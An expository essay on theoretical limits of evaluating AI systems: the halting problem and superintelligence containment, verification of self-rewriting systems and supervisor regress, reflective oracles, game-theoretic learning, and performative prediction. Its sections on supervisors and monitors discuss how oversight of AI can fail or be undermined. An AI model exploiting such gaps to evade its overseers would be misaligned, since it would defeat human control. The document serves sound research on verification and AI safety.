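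*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a small example to estimate how many acceptable systems a sound evaluator has to reject. A system takes a number between 0 and 1 and prints 1 if the number is above some threshold. The system is acceptable if its threshold is at most 0.05. An evaluator that tests it on 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 gets the same answers whether the threshold is 0.04 or 0.06. To be sound, the evaluator has to reject both, and for the same reason it has to reject every acceptable system. In general, n tests leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide somewhere. If the cutoff for acceptable thresholds is in the middle of that gap, a sound evaluator wrongly rejects a range of acceptable systems at least half as wide as the gap.

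This bound assumes that the line falls in a region the tests don't cover. If the evaluator is told that the line is at 0.05, it can test that input, and one answer separates 0.04 from 0.06. The proof also assumes that the evaluator can only run the system. If it can read the threshold, it doesn't need any tests. Similarly, someone who reads a one-line program that doubles whole numbers can tell without running it that none of its infinitely many inputs will produce an odd number.

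A neural network's behaviour is hard to determine by reading the network. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, so they can't carry out every possible computation and undecidability doesn't strictly apply to them. But checking a network's behaviour is NP-hard. No known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Some tools give exact answers about small networks but can take exponentially long. Others are faster but certify the network only on a limited region of inputs.

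### All programs or one program

Most of the public argument has been about the requirement that an evaluator handle every program. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to safety. If a harmful action is added after the last line of any harmless program, the new program does harm exactly when the original halts. A checker that could always determine whether a program would do harm could therefore determine whether any program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

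*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that engineers only need to check the particular programs they build, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have even proved that an operating system is correctly implemented.

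The logic of this reply is sound. The diagonal argument shows that every evaluator misjudges some program, but no program is misjudged by every evaluator, since either an evaluator that accepts everything or one that rejects everything will be right about it. People want a good reason to believe the verdict, though, and they can often find one for a particular program.

CSER goes a little too far in claiming that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Programs that are unpredictable in practice, at least, can be very short. A program of a few lines can search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and halt when it finds one. It will halt only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for centuries.

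Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of the objection by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run arbitrary programs in its work. CSER answers that engineers could build the machine so that it doesn't. That answer was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now, because coding agents spend much of their time running programs they have just written and would be much less useful if they couldn't. Developers can still limit how long those programs run and what they can access. Those limits restore the guarantees of Theorem 3, but also the gap between the bounded score and the true one.

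### Machines that always halt

Melo and colleagues agree that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, by which they mean that a given judge approves its output on every input. They recommend restricting the class of systems by starting from components with proven properties, combining them in ways that preserve those properties, and ensuring that the result always halts.

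If such a system also has inputs of fixed length, one can in principle test them all. For prompts of 200 tokens this again means 10^1000 cases, so Melo and colleagues suggest a method that needs less computation. The judge checks each output as the system produces it, and a filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a default reply that the judge accepts.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of the argument, states that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable too. That is true only if there are also finitely many possible inputs. For example, a program could receive a number n, run some other program for n steps, and print "unsafe" if the other program has finished by then. This program halts on every input. But it prints "unsafe" on some input exactly when the other program eventually halts,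 and no general procedure can determine whether it does.

Agents can also undo the halting guarantee by calling a model in a loop. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This restores the guarantee, but a long task may need more steps than the counter allows.

Melo and colleagues take the CSER reply seriously, since they give up on arbitrary programs and propose building ones that people can check. The weak point is the judge. They assume that someone has already specified what counts as an acceptable output, and they acknowledge that writing this specification is the main practical difficulty. The filter ensures that every output passes the judge, so if the judge is a trained network that rates confident nonsense as a good answer, that nonsense will pass too.

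### Systems that rewrite themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* responds to Melo and colleagues. It accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though perhaps not in any reasonable time. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10^44 positions. But a system that rewrites itself could end up in a different finite configuration, so the unverifiability paper argues that the guarantee has to cover finite configurations of every size. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no program can decide, for every claim in a standard logical language, whether the claim holds in all finite structures. A program can check the structures in order of size and will eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends.

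The reply about particular programs also applies here. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a procedure that decides all claims about every finite size, but many individual claims of this kind have short proofs. For example, programmers can prove that a sorting program correctly sorts lists of any length.

The paper's main result about self-modification has the same limitation. It concerns a fixed rule that turns each version of a system into the next. If the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and the paper's other assumptions hold, no algorithm can determine for every program whether applying the rule once preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

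This conclusion doesn't follow, because a problem can be unsolvable in general and easy for one particular series of programs. Suppose a customer-service agent rewrites its greeting every day, under a rule that never changes this agent's refund code. The agent's behaviour keeps changing, but a proof that its refunds are correct remains valid, even if the same rule would break another program. The paper acknowledges that restricting the permitted changes can remove the obstacle, though it also somewhat limits the system's ability to improve.

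The paper also argues that adding supervisors doesn't help. A supervisor weaker than the system it audits will miss some violations. One strong enough to catch them all is itself a general system that rewrites itself, and nobody can certify in advance that it will stay reliable. Any supervisor added above it has the same problem, much like the regress of ever larger computers. But the claim about weak supervisors assumes that they only observe how the system behaves on a limited set of inputs. A supervisor that reads code can do more, because a small and simple program can check a proof that a large program never overpays a customer, if someone supplies the proof.

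### Which situations count

Even for one program, someone has to decide which situations the verification should cover. The LessWrong post *radical intuitionistic rundumschlag* describes alignment as the search for a single policy that acts correctly in every situation. Limiting the situations is the usual way to make such a problem manageable, but as the post points out, one then has to justify the limits. For example, a proof about an operating system usually assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes. If the processor has a fault, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the machine.

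In a stronger version of this objection, no agent with limited resources can represent all the situations it might face. The world contains other computers, other agents and the agent itself, so the result of an action may depend on any computation at all, and the agent's model of the world will always be incomplete. Adding a monitor doesn't solve this, because the monitor also has limited resources, and combining two incomplete models gives another incomplete one. The argument is meant for agents that work on the open internet or run for a long time without supervision, and doesn't apply to closed settings like chess.

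This objection is already about one system, so it still applies even if engineers only need to verify the systems they build. If a situation is the data that an agent receives, a simple program can list every situation by printing all finite strings of characters in order of length. But no program can always compute what will happen after the agent acts. The objection is therefore convincing when the true score depends on distant consequences, such as whether a patch will turn out to be good for customers. It is much weaker when the score depends only on the output. A proof that the refund function never pays out more than the customer paid covers every input, including those nobody thought of, and needs no model of the internet. A limited model always leaves something out, but it might still include everything that affects the score.

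For a program that issues refunds, "never pays out more than the customer paid" is easy to specify, but "pays the right refund" isn't. The right refund is unclear if the customer paid with a gift card that has since expired, or in a currency that no longer exists. Someone writing a specification can notice such cases and decide how to handle them. A reward model has no written specification. The people who labelled its training data compared replies in the situations they saw, and in other situations there may be no agreed true score.

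## Can an evaluator that answers in probabilities cover every policy, itself included?

A reviewer that can only answer "accept" or "reject" is always wrong about a contrarian patch, but a reviewer that answers with a probability can also give scores in between. If a patch is less likely to succeed the higher its score, an intermediate score may match the patch's chance of success once it has that score. Whether one does depends on how that chance changes with the score.

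### Which reactions lead to a contradiction

In a 1969 theorem, the mathematician William Lawvere identified what diagonal arguments have in common. The theorem concerns tables whose rows and columns have the same labels, such as program texts, and whose cells contain scores. T(a, b) is the score in row a and column b, so each row is a rule that gives every label a score. A table is complete if every rule of some permitted kind appears as a row.

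Now take a reaction r, meaning a function that turns one score into another, and apply it to the diagonal. This produces a rule that gives each label b the score r(T(b, b)). If the table is complete and this rule is of the permitted kind, the rule must be one of the rows, say row k. So T(k, b) = r(T(b, b)) for every b, and in column k this becomes

T(k, k) = r(T(k, k))

The score T(k, k) is therefore a fixed point of r, a value that r maps to itself. So if some reaction turns the diagonal into a permitted rule and has no fixed point, the table can't be complete.

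Swapping "accept" and "reject" is a reaction with no fixed point, which is why the flipped diagonal was missing from the table of verdicts. *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) describes Lawvere's theorem as in some sense the essence of all diagonal arguments. The theorem's consequences include Cantor's theorem, the unsolvability of the halting problem and the existence of programs that print their own code.

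Adding more possible scores doesn't solve the problem by itself. If a judge gives grades from A to E, a reaction can change every grade by moving each one down by one and turning E into A. Even if the judge can use every number from 0 to 1, a reaction can change every score by adding 0.5 to scores below 0.5 and subtracting 0.5 from the rest.

The last reaction jumps, though. As the score rises past 0.5, the result drops from nearly 1 to 0. A continuous reaction has no jumps, and every continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself has a fixed point, where output equals input. The function's graph starts on or above the diagonal line of such points at the left edge, because no output is below 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because no output is above 1. Since the graph is unbroken, it must meet the line somewhere, and it has a fixed point there.

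This is the simplest case of a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer, which covers solid balls in any finite number of dimensions. The theorem also applies to two or three policies that react to one another's scores, because their possible scores form a square or a cube, which can be stretched into a ball. It does not hold for every shape. If a judge's scores were directions on a compass, a quarter turn would be a continuous reaction that changed every score, and the contradiction would return.

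### A score that stays correct

Suppose a new refund function can read its own score s, and then pays the right refund with probability 0.9 − 0.6s. The true score is this probability. For a few possible scores, the results are:

| Score given | Chance of the right refund |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.3 |

The correct score solves s = 0.9 − 0.6s, which gives s = 0.9/1.6 = 0.5625. Like the contrarian patch, the function does worse when its score is higher, but the evaluator can still score it exactly right. An accurate score doesn't make the function good, because the function will still pay the wrong refund about 44% of the time.

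The method still fails if the function has a sharp cutoff and can read its score exactly. Suppose the function pays the right refund with probability 0.9 if its score is below 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. No score is correct, and the closest score, 0.5, is off by 0.4. Sharp cutoffs are easy to write, since any "if" statement can contain one.

Now suppose the function receives only a noisy copy of its score, which is off by a random amount of up to 0.1 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. A score of 0.45 will usually appear to be below the cutoff, but not always. The function's chance of success no longer jumps at the cutoff. As the score s rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1, following the formula 2.5 − 4s. A score of 0.5 is therefore correct, because it gives the function a 0.5 chance of success.

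### Questions with random answers

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, show how to use randomness in a similar way for all programs at once. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about programs able to query that same device. A program can ask it whether some program M prints 1 with probability greater than p, for any fraction p. M may toss coins and may ask the oracle questions of its own, including questions about M. If M always finishes and prints either 0 or 1, the oracle follows these rules:

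- If M prints 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is always "yes".
- If M prints 1 with probability less than p, the answer is always "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

A contrarian program can ask the oracle whether it prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the probability were more than 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes", and the program would never print 1. If it were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no", and the program would always print 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 1/2. The oracle therefore answers "yes" half the time, which the rules permit.

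The random answers don't have to be fifty-fifty. For example, a refund function might query the oracle on whether its chance of success is greater than 0.3, then succeed with probability 0.1 after a "yes" and 0.9 after a "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability q, the function's overall chance of success is 0.9 − 0.8q. By the same reasoning, this has to equal 0.3, so the oracle answers "yes" 75% of the time.

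It is harder to show that one oracle can answer all possible questions consistently, because there are infinitely many programs and they can ask about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues start with a guess at every program's chance of printing 1 and at the oracle's chance of answering "yes" to every question. They then define what counts as an update of this guess:

- For a program that has stopped, the new chance of printing 1 is 1 or 0, depending on what it printed.
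- For a program about to toss a coin, it is the average of the guesses for the two programs it could become.
- For a program about to ask a question, it is a similar average, weighted by the guessed chance of a "yes".
- For each question, the new chance of a "yes" is 1 if the guessed probability is above p and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 will do.

A reflective oracle corresponds to a guess that is one of its own updates. Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists, because a guess may have many updates and the new answers jump at the cutoff p. Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to functions that return a set of points, and Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of his result. On a graph, allowing every number from 0 to 1 at the cutoff fills the jump with a vertical line, so the graph must meet the diagonal.

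### A complete table

Programs that may run forever need another rule. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the definition in which the oracle assigns this program some number between 0.3 and 0.5, and answers questions as if that number were the program's chance of printing 1. In effect, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs.

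This makes it possible to replace any program with one that always finishes:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to 1.
2. Ask the oracle whether the original program prints 1 with probability greater than the midpoint of the interval.
3. Toss a coin. If it lands heads, stop, and print 1 if the answer was "yes" or 0 if it was "no".
4. If it lands tails, keep the upper half of the interval after a "yes" or the lower half after a "no", and return to step 2.

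Each round's coin toss has a 50% chance of ending the procedure, so it finishes with probability 1 and takes two rounds on average. For a program that always finishes and prints 1 with probability 0.3, the oracle's answers begin no, yes, no, no, yes, yes. These are the binary digits of 0.3, with "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. The procedure prints 1 if it ends in a round with a "yes", which happens with probability 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 and so on, adding up to 0.3.

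The procedure finishes even when the original program wouldn't, because it never runs that program. It is at least as likely as the original to print 1, and at least as likely to print 0. If the original always finishes, its probabilities of printing 1 and 0 already add up to 1, so the procedure must match them exactly. This result is called the totalizing lemma.

The lemma gives a complete table, in which the entry T(a, b) is the probability that the procedure prints 1 for program a on input b. Consider any rule that assigns a probability to each input. If a program with access to the oracle always finishes and prints 1 with the assigned probability, that program's row in the table matches the rule. The procedure that fills in the table is also a program of this kind, so the evaluator is among the policies it scores.

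Ordinary programs can't do this. A universal program can run any other program, but it doesn't always finish. No program that always finishes can fill in a table covering all the programs that do, because another program could flip the table's diagonal and so differ from every row. With a reflective oracle, the flipped diagonal is itself a row of the table. It gives each label b the score 1 − T(b, b), so if it is row k, then T(k, k) = 1 − T(k, k), which means T(k, k) = 1/2.

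Policies with sharp cutoffs don't cause trouble either, because they can't read their scores exactly. By repeatedly halving the interval, a policy can find its score to any number of decimal places, but it can never establish that the score is exactly 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this is how the oracle avoids the diagonal argument.

### Why no program can replace the oracle

The earlier proof that a computable evaluator fails even with randomness still holds, because a reflective oracle isn't computable. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) argues that the oracle isn't computable by using another contrarian program. Suppose an ordinary program could estimate, to within 1/3, the oracle's probability of answering "yes" to any question. A contrarian program could then estimate that probability for the question of whether the contrarian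 program itself prints 1 with probability greater than 1/2. It would print 0 if the estimate was above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

This program uses no randomness and never queries the oracle, so its output is always the same. The oracle's answer must therefore also be the same every time, and an error of 1/3 is too small to confuse "always yes" with "always no". The contrarian program can then compute the answer and make it false, which is impossible for a reflective oracle. So the oracle works only because policies can query it but can't compute the probabilities of its random answers.

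Leike and colleagues also show that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning that a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities, although you can't tell how close any particular guess is. The halting problem is limit computable in the same sense. A program can guess whether another program halts by running it and answering "no" until it stops, then "yes". The guesses will eventually be right, but you can't always tell whether a "no" will change.

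The program that approximates the oracle lists all possible questions. At stage k, it looks for a table of answers to the first k questions, with probabilities in steps of 1/2^k. It tests a table by running the programs in those questions for k steps, using the table in place of the oracle, and checking that their behavior so far doesn't conflict with the table. If the table passes, the program tries to extend it to one more question at a higher precision. If no extension passes, it goes back and changes earlier entries. Because a reflective oracle exists, some series of tables can be extended forever, and because each stage has only finitely many tables, every entry converges.

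A contrarian policy can run this approximation for a million steps and then do the opposite of the current guess. That guess will be wrong, but the policy will have taken a definite action, which will be factored into later guesses. The policy can't wait for the final answer because it has no way to determine when the answer is final.

Nobody could use this method in practice, because ten questions give about 10^30 possible tables and real software would need far more questions. The result shows that the oracle is less exotic than its definition suggests, but it doesn't show that a company could build one.

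### Can continuity replace the oracle?

The complete table above covers only rules that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. Mathematicians have also looked for a complete table of continuous rules that doesn't involve programs. According to McCallum, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, became interested in this question through its work on decision theory. Each agent observes another agent and then takes one of two actions, with a probability that varies continuously with what it sees. The question is whether there is a space of possible agents in which every continuous policy belongs to some agent, and small changes to an agent make only small changes to its policy.

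The standard diagonal argument can't rule out an evaluator that answers in probabilities and covers every policy, itself included, because every continuous function from [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. This fact is Brouwer's theorem for the interval, and Lawvere's theorem would give a new proof of it if a space of policies with such an evaluator existed.

McCallum claims to prove that there is no such space, at least if the set of policies has a suitable notion of closeness. He argues that Lawvere's proof is constructive, since it shows which cell of the table holds the fixed point, while Brouwer's theorem has no constructive proof. The table would therefore have to contain the missing information, and he argues that it can't.

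This argument seems to have a gap. It depends on a restricted mathematical world, containing only some of the real numbers, in which some continuous function from the interval to itself has no fixed point. Such functions exist for a square. But for an interval, the proof that a curve must cross a line still works in the restricted worlds McCallum uses, so the function he needs doesn't exist in them. The question may therefore still be open.

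The answer to a stricter version of the question is no. Suppose we can measure the distance between any two agents, and a single limit on how sharply scores can change with that distance applies to the whole table. If agents can be arbitrarily close together, we can construct a continuous policy that changes slightly faster than the limit allows, so it isn't in the table. If they can't, every policy is continuous, and Cantor's argument applies.

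McCallum also gives a positive result for a looser version, which uses a finer standard of closeness when assigning policies to agents than when agents observe one another. Each agent in his construction is an uncountably long string of bits, which he acknowledges may be too big for practical use. For now, reflective oracles are the better answer, because they are known to exist and cover every program.

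### Players who predict each other

Fallenstein and colleagues developed reflective oracles for game theory, where each player has to judge policies that are also judging it. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs that make no random choices, can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If the first chooses heads, the second will choose tails, but then the first should have chosen tails. If they try to predict by running each other's code, each will simulate the other forever.

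With a reflective oracle, a player doesn't need to run its opponent. Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and the player values these at 1 and 0.75. It writes a program that prints 1 with probability

(value of action 1 − value of action 0 + 1) / 2

which is 0.375 here. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes" and action 0 if it is "no". Since 0.375 is less than 1/2, the player takes the $20. The same method works if the payoffs depend on opponents who are consulting the oracle themselves.

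If the two actions are equally good, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, so the player may act at random too. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, both players choose heads half the time. A game can have several equilibria, and different reflective oracles can lead to different ones, so consistency alone doesn't determine which scores the oracle gives.

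### The grain of truth problem

Players usually don't have their opponents' code and have to learn from experience. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever and always choose the best response to their current beliefs. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. This is much like looking for an evaluator that covers a broad range of policies, including its own.

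Small classes of this kind are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. One such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, its best response is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, some best responses fall outside it. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because an agent that learns about its environment usually has to be more powerful than that environment.

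John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that for games like matching pennies, no class of strategies can have all of the following properties, as Wyeth and colleagues summarise them:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** making a simple change to a strategy, such as renaming its actions, gives another strategy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only takes actions the first would take with more than some fixed minimum probability.
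- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The strategies that programs can carry out with a reflective oracle have every property except purity. To show that purity fails, Wyeth and colleagues use a contrarian strategy. In round t, it asks the oracle which action the t-th program on a list of all programs is more likely to take, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list. If it is number 50, it takes an action in round 50 that the contrarian strategy would never take. This diagonal argument shows that the class lacks a property that would have made learning impossible.

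Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different difficulty in 2001. Suppose someone adds a small random real number to each payoff in matching pennies. A player's two actions will then almost never be equal in value, so a rational player will have no reason to randomise. But if neither player randomises, they can't both predict each other and act rationally, because one of them would exploit the other.

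Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players only consider games a program can describe with the oracle's help. There are too few such games to cover all real payoffs. The oracle also affects the players' beliefs because it determines the scores of hypotheses that never finish, which leaves enough freedom to make the two actions exactly equal in value. The reply is correct, but it avoids Foster and Young's theorem by excluding the games the theorem is about. A payoff drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being computable, even with the oracle.

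### From known games to unknown ones

In 2016, Leike and colleagues gave the first solution for a large class, which contains every computable policy and the best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the class. They also found that a grain of truth isn't enough when players don't know which game they are playing. In one example, two players of matching pennies start out convinced that departing from a certain routine will probably leave them with nothing forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the time. The second would often win by playing tails, but never tries it because it thinks doing so is too dangerous.

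Players avoid this trap if they use Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes them explore enough to learn how their opponents and the game behave. In any computable game, the probability that each player is using a nearly best response approaches 1 over time.

Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the 2016 paper, write that it didn't fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They fill the gap by constructing a single strategy that belongs to the class and represents a player's uncertainty about every strategy in it. Players who hold beliefs of this form and respond optimally approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable repeated game whose rules they know.

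All of this assumes that the players share a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is most natural when an agent predicts itself. They apply their results to Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that doesn't plan far ahead. At each step it predicts its own later actions and takes whichever action looks best given those predictions. For this to work well, the agent's real policy should be one of the policies it considers possible, and the reflective oracle provides a class of policies that meets this condition.

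### Learning part of a pattern

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, asks what a predictor gains from being one of its own hypotheses. Solomonoff induction is an idealised way to predict a sequence of bits. It assigns a weight to every hypothesis that a program can express, with more weight for shorter descriptions, and adjusts the weights as the bits arrive. In its usual form, the predictor is harder to compute than its hypotheses. Giving the hypotheses a deterministic oracle doesn't help, because the predictor then needs a stronger oracle.

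With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to the same class as its hypotheses. If a hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor gives any sequence at least 1/2^20, or about a millionth, of the probability the hypothesis gives it. This factor stays the same however long the sequence gets, so the hypothesis can't keep making better predictions forever.

Kusum's contribution is to let hypotheses use the predictor's own forecasts. Suppose the predictor reviews patches one at a time, forecasting whether each will pass its tests and then learning the result. A simple rule determines the results, but the patches follow no pattern. One hypothesis is "use this rule for the test results and the predictor's own forecasts for everything else". This hypothesis agrees with the predictor about the patches, so the two can differ only on the test results. If the hypothesis takes n bits to describe,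 the predictor can give the actual result a probability below 50% at most n + c times, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. This holds even if an adversary chooses the patches. Kusum notes that ordinary Solomonoff induction, by contrast, can fail to learn even that every second bit repeats the one before it.

The same approach covers some policies that react to their forecasts. Suppose the refund function pays correctly with probability 0.9 − 0.6s, where s is the predictor's latest forecast, and each bit records whether it did. That rule is a hypothesis in the class, so with probability 1 the forecasts approach the success probabilities it gives, and both approach 0.5625.

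Kusum also proves that a form of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, holds on every sequence. The work is a fellowship project from August 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. The guarantees also depend on feedback, so they don't help a reviewer that never learns whether its forecasts were right.

### Probabilities of outputs

A reflective oracle reports how likely a program is to print 1, but not whether printing 1 is good. In the game-theoretic work, Fallenstein and colleagues give each player a table that lists the value of every outcome, and the oracle only helps the player find the action with the highest expected value. If the values in the table are wrong, the player will still choose actions that maximize them.

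To score a refund function with the oracle, a company would need to write a test program that runs the function on a randomly chosen order and prints 1 if the refund is right. The oracle could then give the exact probability of success, even for a function that queries the oracle about itself. But the test program has to contain a definition of the right refund. If it uses a reward model instead, the oracle will give only the exact probability that the reward model rates the refund as right.

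The oracle is also much better at measuring average performance than at guaranteeing that nothing will go wrong. Suppose the company writes a program that tries every possible order and prints 0 as soon as it finds a wrong refund. If the refund function has a fault, the oracle must answer "no" when asked whether this program prints 1. If the function is perfect, the search never ends, and the oracle may answer either way. A "yes" would therefore show that the function is perfect, but a perfect function might never get one. Leike and colleagues prove that their limit-computable oracle can't settle every case like this, because it would then solve the halting problem, and a contrarian program could use the solution to defeat it.

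## What if the score changes the behaviour being scored?

A bank that considers a loan applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. The higher rate has this effect even if the applicant never sees the bank's estimate.

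Scoring a policy can change it. A company may assign more engineers to test a patch with a high score, which makes the patch better. If a coding agent scores well, its developers may train it further or give it more computing time. A policy may also read its own score and respond to it, like the refund function that succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.6s, where s is its score. That function has only one correct score, 0.5625, but other policies have several.

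### Several correct scores

Suppose a new testing tool is useful only if at least two of a team's three engineers adopt it. Each engineer sees the tool's score s and adopts it with probability s, independently of the others. All three adopt it with probability s³, and exactly two do with probability 3s²(1 − s), so the tool's chance of success is

r(s) = 3s² − 2s³

A score s is correct if r(s) = s, which simplifies to s(1 − s)(1 − 2s) = 0, so 0, 0.5 and 1 are all correct scores. If the score is 0, nobody adopts the tool and it fails, whereas with a score of 1 everybody adopts the tool and it succeeds.

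Now suppose the evaluator starts with a guess, observes how often the tool succeeds across many teams, and uses that rate as the next score:

| Round | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.352 | 0.648 |
| 2 | 0.284 | 0.716 |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.101 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

The tool and the teams are the same in both columns, so whether the tool succeeds depends only on the first guess. A score of exactly 0.5 would stay there, but a score near 0.5 moves about 1.5 times as far from it each round, because the slope of r there is 1.5. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small errors quickly disappear.

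By round 6, both scores are almost perfectly accurate. Someone who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong with the evaluator that started from 0.4, even though its scores kept nearly every team from using a tool that would have worked.

The philosopher Jenann Ismael describes an extreme case in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019). A machine asked what answer it is about to display can't be wrong. Since every answer is correct, the machine can choose among them based on their effects.

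### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues study what happens when developers deploy a model, collect the resulting data, train a new model on that data, and repeat. They distinguish two kinds of good model:

- A model is **stable** if it has the lowest possible error on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining on that data gives the same model again.
- A model is **optimal** if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data that its own deployment produces.

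The paper's example is a biased coin, but it works equally well with patches. Suppose half of all patches are small and half are large. An evaluator gives small ones a score of 0.5 + θ and large ones 0.5 − θ, and training sets θ. Because patches with higher scores get more testing, small ones succeed with probability 0.65 + 0.25θ and large ones with probability 0.35 − 0.25θ.

The stable choice is θ = 0.15/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2. Small patches then score 0.7 and succeed 70% of the time, so the scores are exactly right, and the average squared error is 0.21. The optimal choice is θ = 0.15/(1 − 2 × 0.25) = 0.3. Small patches then score 0.8 but succeed only 72.5% of the time. The average squared error still falls to 0.205, because the exaggerated scores make the results more predictable.

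Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The minimum curvature of the error, γ, measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best one, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

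For a single score and squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that changing the score always changes the chance of success by a smaller amount. The refund function meets this condition, since raising its score by 0.1 lowers its chance of success by 0.06. If its score starts at 0, the next scores are 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.490, 0.606 and so on, approaching 0.5625. The testing tool doesn't meet the condition, because its slope reaches 1.5 in the middle.

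Retraining can also continue forever without settling. In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the score is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the scores alternate between 1 and 0. Perdomo and colleagues show that this kind of failure is possible if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped. For example, if the error curve is a straight line instead of a bowl, even very weak feedback can make the model jump between extremes. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) extends the guarantee to somewhat stronger feedback by using the last two rounds instead of just the latest. Using more than the last five rounds makes the guarantee weaker than using the latest round alone.

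### Stable scores can be the worst ones

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the feedback is weak and the error is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that with stronger feedback, the only stable model can have the highest error of any model, even when retraining is guaranteed to converge.

Suppose a tool given a score of s succeeds with probability 0.1 + 0.8s. The only correct score is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25 because the tool then succeeds half the time. A score of 1 is slightly too high, since the tool then succeeds 90% of the time, but its average squared error is only 0.1. An evaluator that starts at 1 and retrains on the results will move to 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and so on toward 0.5. Each round corrects an error in the previous score, but the tool's success rate falls from 90% toward 50%, where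 the results are hardest to predict.

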